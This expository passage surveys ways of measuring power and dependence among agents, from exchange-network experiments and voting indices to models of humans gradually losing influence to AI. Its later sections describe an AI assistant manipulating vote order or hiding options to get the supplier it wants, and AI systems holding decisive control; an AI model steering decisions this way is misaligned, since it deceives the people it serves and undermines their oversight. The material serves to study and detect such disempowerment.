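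Plans are the weakest part. Sichman and Demazeau assume that agents don't make new plans as they go, but use plans they already have or adopt ones that a partner proposes. LLM agents make new plans all the time. If M stopped paying, P might find a seller who accepts an invoice, or ask an employee for help. A map based on written plans would then exaggerate how much P needs M. It could also miss a need if P started to rely on an outside service that isn't in any written plan.

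*A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2021) describes dependence using the rules that agents follow and the messages they exchange, without using their goals. The observer chooses a result and asks which groups can bring it about by following their rules, whatever everyone else does. In the paper's example, two trains approach a tunnel with room for only one, and the more urgent train goes first. Neither train can guarantee safe passage by following its own rule, but the two together can. A group that can bring about the chosen result and gets no input from outside forms an independent component.

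For the purchasing team, the observer could choose "the order is paid" as the result without asking what M wants. But this framework requires each agent's rule to fix a single action for any given situation and set of messages, whereas an LLM agent may respond differently to the same message at different times. The time needed to check a system this way can also grow exponentially with the system's size, although Luo and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the system into layers.

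## Which position in a network gives an agent bargaining power?

A dependence network shows whom each agent needs. The terms an agent can get also depend on whom its partners could deal with instead, and on what options those others have in turn. Emerson had mostly studied one pair of agents at a time, but from the 1970s he and other sociologists studied whole networks in the laboratory. They found that the most central agent often does not get the best terms.

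Suppose five agents stand in a line (the letters have nothing to do with the purchasing team):

```
A — B — C — D — E
```

Two neighbours who agree on a deal split 24 points however they like, and each agent can close only one deal per round. C is the most central agent because it is at most two steps from everyone else and anything that travels from one half of the line to the other goes through it. As Bozzo and Franceschet note, C ranks first on all the traditional centrality scores that take into account more than an agent's direct links.

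C has two possible partners but is nevertheless in a poor position. A, C and E can deal only with B or D, so at most two of the three get a deal in any round. The one that misses out has a reason to ask for less next time. If C got nothing this round, it may next offer B 13 points and keep 11, and A must then match that offer or risk missing out. B and D don't face this pressure, because B can always go to A and D can always go to E, and neither A nor E has anyone else to deal with.

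### The experiment of 1983

Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested this with people in 1983. They used the same line, except that A and E could also deal with each other, but for only 8 points. Their design became the standard in the field, according to *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016). The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to a position for the whole session. Participants sent offers and counter-offers until they agreed or ran out of time, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing. The experimenters also restricted what participants knew, to limit the influence of any wish for fairness.

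The researchers simulated the same network on a computer, along with three larger ones in which several arms branch off from one central agent. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, gives the average number of points, out of 24, that agents in B's position earned per deal:

| Network | From the central agent | From a captive neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 people | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 simulated agents | 16.96 | 17.94 |
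| 7 simulated agents | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 simulated agents | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 simulated agents | 19.34 | 20.00 |

An even split would give each side 12 points. B got more than that from both neighbours, so C kept only about 10 points per deal despite being the most central. The people in B's position still took much less than they could have. A and E could each expect about 4 points from dealing with each other, so B might have pushed them down almost to that level and kept nearly 20. The simulated agents came closer to this limit, but their behaviour depended on rules the researchers had written. The only evidence here from people is for the five-person network.

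### Counting paths

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton published a rival account in 1988. They agreed that B and D are the strong positions but criticised the theory Cook and Emerson's group had used to explain this. They proposed finding strong positions by counting paths.

A direct partner helps an agent. A partner's other partner hurts it, because the partner then has somewhere else to go. An agent one step further out helps again, because it gives that competitor something else to do. So paths with an odd number of steps count in an agent's favour and paths with an even number count against it. Centrality Zoo's *graph theoretic power index gpi*, an entry in an online catalogue of network scores, gives the formula as

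$$\text{GPI}(i) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{k-1} m_{ik},$$

where $m_{ik}$ is the number of paths of length $k$ from agent $i$ that have nothing in common except their starting point.

In the line, B has two paths of length 1 (to A and C), one of length 2 (to D) and one of length 3 (to E), so its index is $2 - 1 + 1 = 2$. C has two paths of length 1 and two of length 2, so its index is 0. A has one path of each length from 1 to 4, so its index is also 0. B and D therefore have an advantage over their neighbours, and C is no better off than the agents at the ends.

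*Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks* (Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Markovsky and colleagues, 1996) describes how this work led to a distinction between strong and weak power. In the line of five, an agent with strong power can keep improving its terms until its partners have almost nothing left, because someone has to miss out in every round. In a line of four, A-B-C-D, everyone can get a deal if A deals with B and C deals with D. A and D miss out only when B and C deal with each other. B and C therefore have a limited advantage, which researchers call weak power.

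The path index is 1 for everyone in the line of four, so it doesn't show this weaker advantage. Researchers instead calculate how likely each agent is to get a deal if all agents choose partners at random and try again when a choice is not mutual. In the line of four, B and C always get a deal, and A and D do with probability 0.75. In the line of five, B and D always get a deal, and A and E do with probability 0.69. C, in the centre, is the most likely to miss out, since it gets a deal with probability of about 0.63.

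In 1995, the sociologist Noah Friedkin found a five-agent network that the path index could not classify, a flaw nobody had noticed for seven years. Four of the agents form a square, and the fifth, the tail, is linked only to one corner, X. The corner opposite X is Y, and the other two corners are the sides. Each side can deal with X or Y. The index ranks X highest, then Y, then the sides.

The 1988 theory assumed that an agent with only stronger partners prefers the weakest of them, so both sides would choose Y. The network then splits into a pair (X and the tail) and a line of three with Y in the middle. But in these smaller networks Y has a higher index than X, so the sides should prefer X. That changes the indices again, and the calculation never settles. Simulations suggested that X and Y both have strong power.

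The fix was to assume that a very weak agent has no preference between two stronger partners when one is only a little weaker than the other, because it will lose nearly everything to either. But other networks caused new problems, and the final procedure needed seven extra rules. Since experts can overlook such a flaw in a network of five agents, a monitor should test any power index on small networks with known results before applying it to large ones.

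Later experiments favoured the path-counting tradition. Neuhofer and colleagues report that when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, a descendant of the path index predicted best and the theory from Cook's side came ninth. Willer had helped develop the winning theory, but Buskens and van de Rijt, who had a competing theory, used the same data and also found that the path-based model did better than theirs. Most of these theories could handle only about a dozen agents. A later method cuts large networks into smaller parts, but it works only if the network has few links for its size.

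In most of these experiments, people negotiate binding agreements. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 1999) instead studied people who did favours for each other without knowing whether they would get anything back. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, strong participants used their power less in such exchanges. Other experiments found that people stay with a familiar partner even when a better one is available. In a three-person network that Cook and Gillmore studied in 1984, the two weak participants often formed a coalition against the strong one, and the two sides then shared the profits almost equally. Counting paths can't show whether agents will behave in any of these ways, and LLM agents may behave differently from people.

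### Does one deal exclude another?

C is weak only because each agent is limited to one deal per round. If B could deal with A and C in the same round, C would not have to outbid A. Cook and colleagues call a network negatively connected if a deal in one relation prevents a deal in another, and positively connected if a deal in one relation depends on a deal in another. For example, messages usually travel through positively connected networks, because an agent can't pass on news it hasn't received.

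Deals can also be independent, meaning one neither prevents nor enables another. Some researchers, including Neuhofer and colleagues, count this as a positive connection, which makes their results easy to misread. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (2013) avoids the ambiguity by using separate names: exclusion when one deal rules out another, inclusion when an agent needs several deals together, and null connection when deals don't affect each other.

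*Inclusion and ordering* uses "inclusion" for a situation in which an agent must exchange with two or more others before it benefits from any of the exchanges. The planner P in the purchasing team is an example, since it needs both offers and a payment to complete an order. P also has to get the offers before it can ask for a payment. If P has to pay a search agent for the offers and the payment agent M then refuses to pay for the order, P has spent that money for nothing. M can therefore hold out for better terms than if P had come to it first. *Inclusion and ordering* predicts that needing several deals and needing them in a fixed order have a larger effect on power together than either has alone.

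So an agent whose deals support each other doesn't necessarily gain power by making more of them. It may just have more partners that can demand better terms by threatening to withdraw.

### Bonacich's measure

Cook and colleagues had called for a more general idea of centrality that would also work for their networks, and Bonacich proposed one. He gives each agent a score that depends on its neighbours' scores, which can raise or lower it. Each neighbour $j$ of agent $i$ contributes a fixed amount $\alpha$, plus its own score multiplied by a number $\beta$:

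$$c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(\alpha + \beta c_j).$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two agents are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The matrix $A$ is the table of all these numbers, and has nothing to do with agent A. If $c$ is the column of all the scores, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $I$ is the identity matrix (which leaves any column unchanged), the equations for all the agents become

$$c = \alpha A\mathbf{1} + \beta A c.$$

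Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \beta A)c = \alpha A\mathbf{1}$, and therefore

$$c = \alpha (I - \beta A)^{-1} A\mathbf{1}.$$

The column $A\mathbf{1}$ lists how many neighbours each agent has. The number $\alpha$ only sets the scale, and $\beta$ determines how neighbours' scores affect an agent's own score.

For the line, let $\alpha = 1$. By symmetry A and E have the same score, and so do B and D, which leaves three equations:

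$$c_A = 1 + \beta c_B, \qquad c_B = 2 + \beta(c_A + c_C), \qquad c_C = 2 + 2\beta c_B.$$

Putting the first and third into the second gives $c_B = (2 + 3\beta)/(1 - 3\beta^2)$, and the other scores follow:

| $\beta$ | A and E | B and D | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.19 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.10 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In this line, C ranks first whenever $\beta$ is positive, because an agent then gains from having well-connected neighbours. B and D rank first whenever $\beta$ is negative, because an agent then gains from having neighbours with few options. At $\beta = -0.3$, the ranking also matches a small difference in Cook and colleagues' results, where the central participant got slightly better terms from B than the participants at the ends did. Cook and colleagues had expected the centre and the ends to be equally weak. At $\beta = -0.5$,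 B and D have all the power, as in the theory of strong power.

The measure can also be written as a sum over paths:

$$c = \alpha\left(A\mathbf{1} + \beta A^2\mathbf{1} + \beta^2 A^3\mathbf{1} + \dots\right).$$

When $\beta$ is negative, paths of odd length add to the score and paths of even length reduce it, as in the path index, but longer paths count for less and a path may pass through the same agent more than once. The sum converges only if $|\beta|$ is smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$. This eigenvalue is the rate at which the number of paths grows with their length. For the line, the limit on $|\beta|$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

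If $\beta$ is positive, it can stand for the probability that an agent passes on a message or an order. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is then the expected number of transmissions that an agent sets off. Bonacich illustrates this with a hierarchy in which a boss directs one middle manager, who directs two workers. The manager scores higher than the boss when $\beta$ is below 0.5, because the manager gives orders directly to more people. Above 0.5, the boss scores higher because enough of the boss's orders reach the workers. An analyst studying LLM agents that delegate work would therefore need to know both who instructs whom and how reliably the agents pass instructions on.

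A negative $\beta$ doesn't always rank agents correctly. In the seven-agent network, a central agent has three neighbours, each of which has one captive neighbour of its own. In the simulations, the three agents in between did best. But the scores are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 from the centre outwards for any $\beta$, so the central agent always leads. The ratio stays fixed because each agent's neighbours have, in total, twice as many links as the agent itself, so longer paths add no information. The path index does better here, giving 2 to the agents in between and 0 to all the others.

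Bonacich repaired his measure by letting the captive agents count towards their neighbours' scores but not the reverse. The agents in between then score highest at $\beta = -0.4$, but not at $-0.3$. He admitted that this fix was ad hoc, and it would be hard to defend in a network whose results nobody knew in advance.

He also suggested finding the value of $\beta$ that best fits known results and using it to describe the network. For example, he and a colleague had found that the most central American railroads of the late 19th century, judged by shared directors, were not especially powerful. The powerful firms were those at the centre of separate groups, as one would expect with a negative $\beta$. This approach requires an independent record of who had power, because without one an analyst could choose a $\beta$ that puts an agent they already suspect at the top.

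### Power from weak neighbours

Bozzo and Franceschet wanted a measure that did not require anyone to choose $\beta$. In theirs, an agent's power is the sum of the reciprocals of its neighbours' powers:

$$x_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{x_j}.$$

A neighbour with power 2 adds 0.5 to an agent's power, and a neighbour with power 0.5 adds 2. So an agent is powerful if it has many weak neighbours.

Unfortunately, the equation has no solution for the line of five. A's only neighbour is B, so $x_A = 1/x_B$. C's neighbours are B and D, which have equal power, so $x_C = 2/x_B$. B's power should then be

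$$x_B = \frac{1}{x_A} + \frac{1}{x_C} = x_B + \frac{x_B}{2},$$

which is impossible for any positive number.

Bozzo and Franceschet proved that the equation has a solution exactly when the network has a property called total support. A network has total support if every link appears in at least one way of dividing the whole network into linked pairs and closed rings, with every agent in exactly one pair or ring. The line of five has no rings and an odd number of agents, so it can't be divided this way and has no solution. A line of four can be divided into A-B and C-D, but no division includes the link between B and C, so it has no solution either. A ring of five does have a solution.

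For other networks, they add a small amount $\delta$ to each agent's link with itself. This represents power that an agent has regardless of its position, and it guarantees a solution. With $\delta = 0.15$, the value they use in their examples, the line of five gives about 2.87 for B and D, 0.87 for C and 0.60 for A and E. With $\delta = 0.05$, the order stays the same, but B's score rises to 4.81 and C's falls to 0.51, so B appears more than nine times as powerful as C instead of about three times. Because the scores depend on the choice of $\delta$, only the ranking means much in a network without total support.

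A simpler version, which always works, has each agent divide one hour equally among its neighbours. B gets all of A's hour and half of C's, for a total of 1.5. C gets half an hour each from B and D, for a total of 1, and A gets half an hour from B. This gives the right order with no equation to solve, and shows why captive neighbours are valuable. But it only accounts for agents up to two steps away, so B also gets 1.5 in the line of four, where its position is weaker.

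Bozzo and Franceschet applied the full measure to Europe's natural gas pipelines. They treated the network as negatively connected, because a country can't sell the same gas twice. Germany came out as both central and powerful, while Norway was central but not powerful. Italy was powerful despite not being central, because most of its pipeline partners, such as Tunisia, Libya and Slovenia, had few other options. Power and centrality were moderately correlated across countries because both rise with the number of links. After removing that effect, the correlation was negative. Bozzo and Franceschet compared their measure only with other measures, not with the prices countries paid, so the study doesn't show that Italy got better terms than Norway.

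### Agents that can be copied

The one-deal limit often doesn't hold for AI agents, because a company can run extra copies of a program. This can change who has the strong position.

Suppose A, C and E are planning agents that each need one document translated per round. B can translate for A or C, and D can translate for C or E. If B and D can each handle only one document per round, at least one planner always goes without, so the translators can demand high prices. Now suppose their owners can run as many copies of them as they like, at almost no cost. B can then serve both A and C, so it can't threaten A with working for C instead. But C still needs only one translation, so B and D will underbid each other to provide it, and C will get the best price of anyone. A and E can't start such a contest because each has only one possible translator. The extra copies move C from a weak position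 to the strongest one without changing any links.

Bonacich's measure uses one $\beta$ for the whole network, but no single value describes this case because B's deals no longer exclude each other while C's still do. An analyst would have to model each agent's capacity separately. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) addresses a related problem among firms that share technology. It develops a family of power indices for such sharing and extends their theoretical basis to exchange networks, including ones where the coefficients for passing effects along the network are not positive.

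The choice of $\beta$ is easier where all the agents face similar limits. If one use of an agent rules out another, for example because the agents must share scarce hardware or a human reviewer's time, $\beta$ should be negative. If agents pass on information or authority they have received, it should be positive. If their services are independent, it should be zero, and each agent's score is then its number of neighbours. In every case, as Bonacich warns, the scores can be very misleading if agents also differ in other ways, such as the value of what they offer.

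Copying a program also doesn't copy everything that makes it useful. A second copy of the payment agent M can't pay anyone unless the company lets it use the payment credential. If the company does, M can no longer make the other agents compete with each other, though they still have no alternative to M.

The right sign for $\beta$ can change during the day. Suppose a translation service can handle a hundred documents at once, and has fifty customers at night but two hundred at noon, so that they compete with each other only at noon. An analyst who set $\beta$ to zero because the service's deals were independent at night would get the wrong ranking at noon.

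## How can one measure whose consent a collective decision needs?

Measures of bargaining position apply when agents make separate deals with each other. Groups also make decisions that bind all their members, such as a board's vote or a payment that needs several agents' approval. In such decisions, an agent's power depends on whether the decision can go ahead without it. Mathematicians began to measure this for voting bodies in the 1940s, and researchers have recently applied similar ideas to groups that include both people and AI systems.

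### Fifty votes, forty-nine votes and one vote

*Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, an interactive tool from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, compares members' votes with their power. It uses a well-known example in which shareholders A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass.

A coalition wins if its members have at least 51 votes between them. B and C have only 50, so every winning coalition includes A. A member is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it:

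| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 99 | A and B |
| A, C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B, C | 100 | A |

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, is each member's share of these critical positions. A holds three of the five positions and B and C hold one each, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Lionel Penrose had proposed the same idea in 1946, but it was largely forgotten.

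Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published a different index in 1954. They imagined the members joining a coalition one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is the pivot, and a member's index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which it is the pivot:

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
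| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is the pivot in four of the six orderings, and B and C are each the pivot in one. Their Shapley-Shubik shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Both indices give C as much power as B, although B has 49 times as many votes. A needs one more vote to win, and either B or C can supply it. B's other 48 votes make no difference, because B still can't win without A. If B and C swapped votes, the same coalitions would win.

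A proposal needs the consent of A and of either B or C, written $A \wedge (B \vee C)$. This is the same pattern as in the purchasing team, where the planner P needs the payment agent M and either of the search agents S1 and S2. Counting votes is as misleading in this case as counting messages was for that team.

Real voting bodies show the same effect. HKUST's lecture notes *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance* give the example of a Canadian parliament in which the Liberals had 109 seats, the Tories 107, the New Democrats 31 and others 17. Any two of the three main parties had a majority, so the New Democrats had as much voting power as the Liberals. The others were "dummies", members with no voting power, because they could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

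Banzhaf wanted to show that the board of Nassau County, New York, was unfair in this way. In his account, its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16. Any two of the largest three could pass a measure, and the other three were dummies. With a quota of 19, all six would have been critical in some coalition, so an analyst needs to know the exact rule before calculating each member's power.

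### Consent, influence and prizes

To find whose consent a decision needs, it is better to list the minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, because neither index measures this directly. In the shareholder example, they are A with B and A with C. A belongs to both, so it has a veto. B and C have no veto individually, but they can block a proposal if both refuse.

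A's veto lets it stop every proposal but not pass one alone. A member who can do both is a dictator, and all the others are dummies. If A bought C's vote, it would have 51 votes and become a dictator, and B's 49 votes could never change the outcome.

The two indices give A different shares because they suit different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish a voter's influence over the outcome from the share of a fixed prize that the voter can expect. The Banzhaf approach suits the first idea. If the other members vote by tossing coins, A's vote decides the result with probability 3/4, because it matters unless both B and C vote no. B's vote matters only if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability 1/4. Likewise, C's vote matters only if A votes yes and B votes no, which also has probability 1/4.

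These probabilities add up to 5/4, and dividing each by that sum gives the Banzhaf shares. But influence isn't a fixed quantity that members divide among themselves. In *Voting power measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2005) argue that researchers wrongly treated influence like a payoff that can be transferred and added up.

Dividing by the sum can hide changes in members' power. Suppose three members have one vote each. Under majority rule, each member's vote settles the result with probability 1/2, because the other two must disagree. Under a unanimity rule, the probability is 1/4, because the other two must both vote yes. Each member's share is 1/3 in both cases. An analyst who recorded only shares would miss that switching from majority rule to unanimity halved each member's chance of settling the result and gave everyone a veto.

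Both indices use only the voting rules, so an analyst can compare two sets of rules without predicting how anyone will vote. Felsenthal and Machover defend this approach against critics who call it worthless for actual politics. But HKUST warns that no mathematical theory will capture everything that happens behind the scenes, such as party loyalty, persuasion and bribes.

Correlated votes are an especially serious problem with LLM agents. Suppose a company lets five agents approve large payments by majority, and three of them are copies of the same model. Under these rules, each agent has a power index of 1/5. But if the three copies always vote the same way, they decide every vote and the other two agents have no influence. An analyst would have to check both how often the agents agree and whether they agree for the same bad reasons.

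### From votes to joint output

Shapley had introduced a more general measure a few years before the voting index. The Shapley value divides up anything a group produces together. It asks how much an agent adds when it joins the agents already present, and averages the answer over all orderings:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

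Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ can produce without the others, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. For votes, $v(S)$ is 1 if the group $S$ wins and 0 if it loses, and the formula gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

Suppose P, M and one search agent can complete 6 orders an hour, and 10 with both search agents. Without P, without M or without any search agent, they complete none. The logger L adds nothing. The other four agents can join in 24 orders. S1 comes last in six of these and adds 4 orders an hour each time. In two more, it joins after P and M but before S2, and adds 6. In the remaining 16 it adds nothing, because P or M is still missing. Its Shapley value is

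$$\frac{6 \times 4 + 2 \times 6}{24} = 1.5.$$

The next table compares the values with the losses from a removal test on single agents:

| Agent | Shapley value | Orders lost per hour without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 3.5 | 10 |
| M | 3.5 | 10 |
| S1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| S2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| L | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's output of 10, while the losses add up to 28. Shapley proved that his value is the only one that always divides up the whole output, treats interchangeable agents equally, gives nothing to agents that add nothing, and can be added across separate tasks. These are good properties for sharing credit or profits. The removal test is more useful for predicting what happens if an agent fails or refuses to work. Without M, for example, the team would lose all ten orders, although M's Shapley value is 3.5.

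Calculating exact values also takes a lot of computation, because 20 agents can form about a million possible groups. Analysts can estimate the values from a random sample of orderings, but they still need to know what each group they encounter could produce.

The formula assumes that this output doesn't depend on what the other agents do. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) describes a case in which it does. Four peasants sell work to a landowner. The hourly wage is 20 minus the total hours they offer, and nobody will work for less than 1. Counting only earnings above that minimum, each peasant earns about 14.4 if all four act alone. If two of them form a union and choose their hours jointly, the wage rises, but the two outsiders respond by working more. The union members earn 11.3 each, and the outsiders earn 22.6 each. If all four join, each earns 22.6. So the value of a two-member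 union depends on what the outsiders do, and uniting against a stronger party can leave the members worse off if some of the weaker ones stay out.

De Luca also objects that players in these indices can only be in or out of a coalition. The indices leave out what individuals do to each other, including threats and promises. He notes that Grossi and Turrini used the Shapley value to build a measure of dependence in games, but a contribution to joint output is not the same as power over another agent.

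### Counting the people in decisive coalitions

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to need people. This could happen without any AI system seizing control, because each handover can seem reasonable to those who make it.

This is hard to detect without a measure of influence. Moon and Boudreaux, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, proposed one in April 2026 in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Their model identifies decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants whose agreement settles a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from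 being decisive.

They propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how widely the ability to settle decisions is spread
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, which includes how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

They also describe three ways in which people could lose influence. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. For example, if a five-member board that decides by majority loses two members, the minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two, and their number falls from ten to three.

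In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. Suppose the board keeps five seats but gives two of them to AI agents. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but nine of them now include at least one AI agent. This change appears only in the coalitions' composition, not in their number or size.

In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide, and may have no vote themselves. Suppose three managers choose between the suppliers Red, Blue and Green by majority. The first manager ranks them Red, Blue, Green; the second Blue, Green, Red; and the third Green, Red, Blue. Different majorities prefer Red to Blue, Blue to Green, and Green to Red. If the managers always vote for the supplier they prefer in each pair, an AI assistant that schedules the votes can get any supplier it wants. To get Red, it puts Blue against Green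 first. Blue wins, and then loses to Red. To get Green, it starts with Red against Blue.

Any two managers can still decide every vote, so someone who counted only voters would see no change. The same is true of an assistant that leaves Green off the list. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI excluded. An analyst can make this control visible by counting the assistant as a participant. If a supplier can win only when the assistant lists it and two managers vote for it, then the assistant belongs to every minimal coalition and has a veto. To work this out, though, the analyst has to know about options that never reached the managers.

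### Does one decisive coalition mean that people have lost control?

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far a group is from it.

Adding members to a decisive coalition normally leaves it decisive, so every decisive coalition contains a minimal one. If there is only one minimal coalition, every decisive coalition contains it. Each of its members can therefore veto any decision, and nobody outside it has any formal influence. If the group also decides on changes to its own rules, outsiders cannot vote themselves back in.

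But two familiar arrangements meet this definition without any AI. If five people must decide everything unanimously, the only minimal coalition is all five. Unanimity is also the rule under which a decision most needs each person's consent. Under a human dictator, the only minimal coalition is the dictator alone. Power is extremely concentrated in that case, but it hasn't moved to AI.

People can also lose all their influence without the group ever reaching the end state. If three AI agents decide everything by majority, there are three minimal coalitions, and none includes a person. The next table compares several rules:

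| Who decides, and how | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | With people only | With AI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 people, majority | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, unanimity | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AI agents, majority | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AI agents, majority | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 people and 1 AI agent, unanimity | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
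| 3 AI agents, majority | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 AI agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the three metrics can distinguish concentration of power from a shift of power to AI. An analyst can tell unanimity from dictatorship by the size of the coalitions, and a human dictator from an AI one by their composition. The end state reflects neither size nor composition, so it is a poor warning sign on its own. An analyst would learn more by checking whether AI agents can settle a decision without people, and whether people can settle one without AI.

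The answers can change abruptly when a single seat changes hands. If a five-member board goes from two AI agents to three, the AI agents become able to outvote the people. The board of four people and one AI agent can't do anything without the AI agent's approval, even though it would satisfy a requirement that every decisive coalition contain people, or even that most of the coalition's members be people.

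Formal rules may also reveal little about who really decides. Suppose a manager must approve every purchase but has ten seconds for each and accepts whatever the AI system recommends. Formally, every decisive coalition includes the manager and none includes the AI system. RAND's interview suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the recommendations may be good or the manager may no longer be able to tell when they are bad. Giving the manager some recommendations with deliberate mistakes would help distinguish these cases.

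In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might be permanent. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. Only the first reason follows from who belongs to the decisive coalitions. The other two concern dependence on AI and could apply long before any AI system has a vote.

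### Influence without a vote

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* takes up the case of the manager who follows advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who receives messages from an AI adviser (the "oracle") and decides what to do. The adviser's influence can grow over time as a result of their interaction. The paper defines an index of what the person has lost by time $t$:

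$$Dis_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{beh}}_t\big].$$

The first term is what the person could have achieved from the starting situation $x_0$ with no adviser. The second is the expected value of what happens from time $t$ onward, given how the person actually behaves with the adviser. Both terms measure value by $u_0$, the goals the person had at the beginning.

For example, suppose the manager could have made purchases worth 10 without advice. If advice raises this to 12, the index is −2, and the manager has gained. Suppose the manager later loses touch with the other suppliers, and the adviser's recommendations get worse. If the purchases are then worth only 7, the index is 3.

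Comparing outcomes with what would happen without the adviser avoids treating all influence as harmful. But a benevolent adviser lowers the index, so a manager who would be helpless without one could still have a negative score. Such a manager is in much the same position as the agents that need M while M pays everything on request. To detect this dependence, an analyst should also check what the manager could still achieve if the advice stopped or became hostile. The paper defines a separate quantity for what people can still secure by their own choices, and shows that, under certain assumptions, this quantity falls as the adviser's influence grows.

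The model leaves out changes in what the person wants, which the paper leaves to future work. For example, a manager who came to prefer the adviser's favourite supplier would have lost influence in a different way. The index also requires an estimate of how the manager would have done without advice. A company could get one from an experiment that randomly gives advice to some managers but not others. A society that already uses AI everywhere may have nobody left to use as a comparison.

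Researchers haven't settled on a definition of gradual disempowerment either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), published two months after Moon and Boudreaux's model, calls for research towards a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. It repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues (2025): distinguishing helpful AI assistance from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measuring which countermeasures work. Counting coalitions helps mostly with finding thresholds. It is less useful for distinguishing assistance from displacement, because the same assistant can do either without any change in who votes.

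### Finding the weakest point in a network

Many collective outcomes, such as market prices and public opinion, emerge as people react to each other rather than from a vote. Equilibria Network, a research group, has proposed using the same mathematics for markets, information networks and democratic institutions. In each case, an analyst draws a network whose links represent influence, marks each participant as human or AI, and tracks how the network's structure changes.

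The main tool is the graph Laplacian, a table of numbers that describes how differences between neighbours even out. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between agents $i$ and $j$. If $W$ is the table of these strengths, and $D$ has each agent's total strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Laplacian is

$$L = D - W.$$

Suppose each agent $i$ has a number $x_i$, such as the price it thinks is right. The total disagreement across all links is then

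$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2.$$

Disagreement across a strong link adds a lot to this sum, and disagreement across a weak one adds little. If everyone agrees, the sum is zero, which is why the smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero. (An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some vector $x$, not all zeros, satisfies $Lx = \lambda x$.) The second eigenvalue is the smallest disagreement possible when the numbers average zero and aren't all the same, relative to their size:

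$$\lambda_2 = \min_{\sum_i x_i = 0,\ x \neq 0} \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The numbers that achieve this minimum form the Fiedler vector. To keep the sum small, they must be similar within tightly linked groups and change sign where links are weak. The sign of an agent's number therefore shows which side of the network's weakest point it is on. When $\lambda_2$ is small, the two sides are weakly connected and take a long time to agree. If agents gradually move towards their neighbours' prices, the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks at the rate $\lambda_2$, over a time of roughly $1/\lambda_2$.

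The researchers illustrate this with a market of four human and four AI traders. Links within each group have strength 1, and two links between the groups have strength 0.1. The researchers report a second eigenvalue of 0.19 and a third of 2.0. The Fiedler vector is positive for all the humans and negative for all the AI traders. The researchers conclude that prices take about 5 units of time to even out between humans and AI traders, compared with 0.5 within each group.

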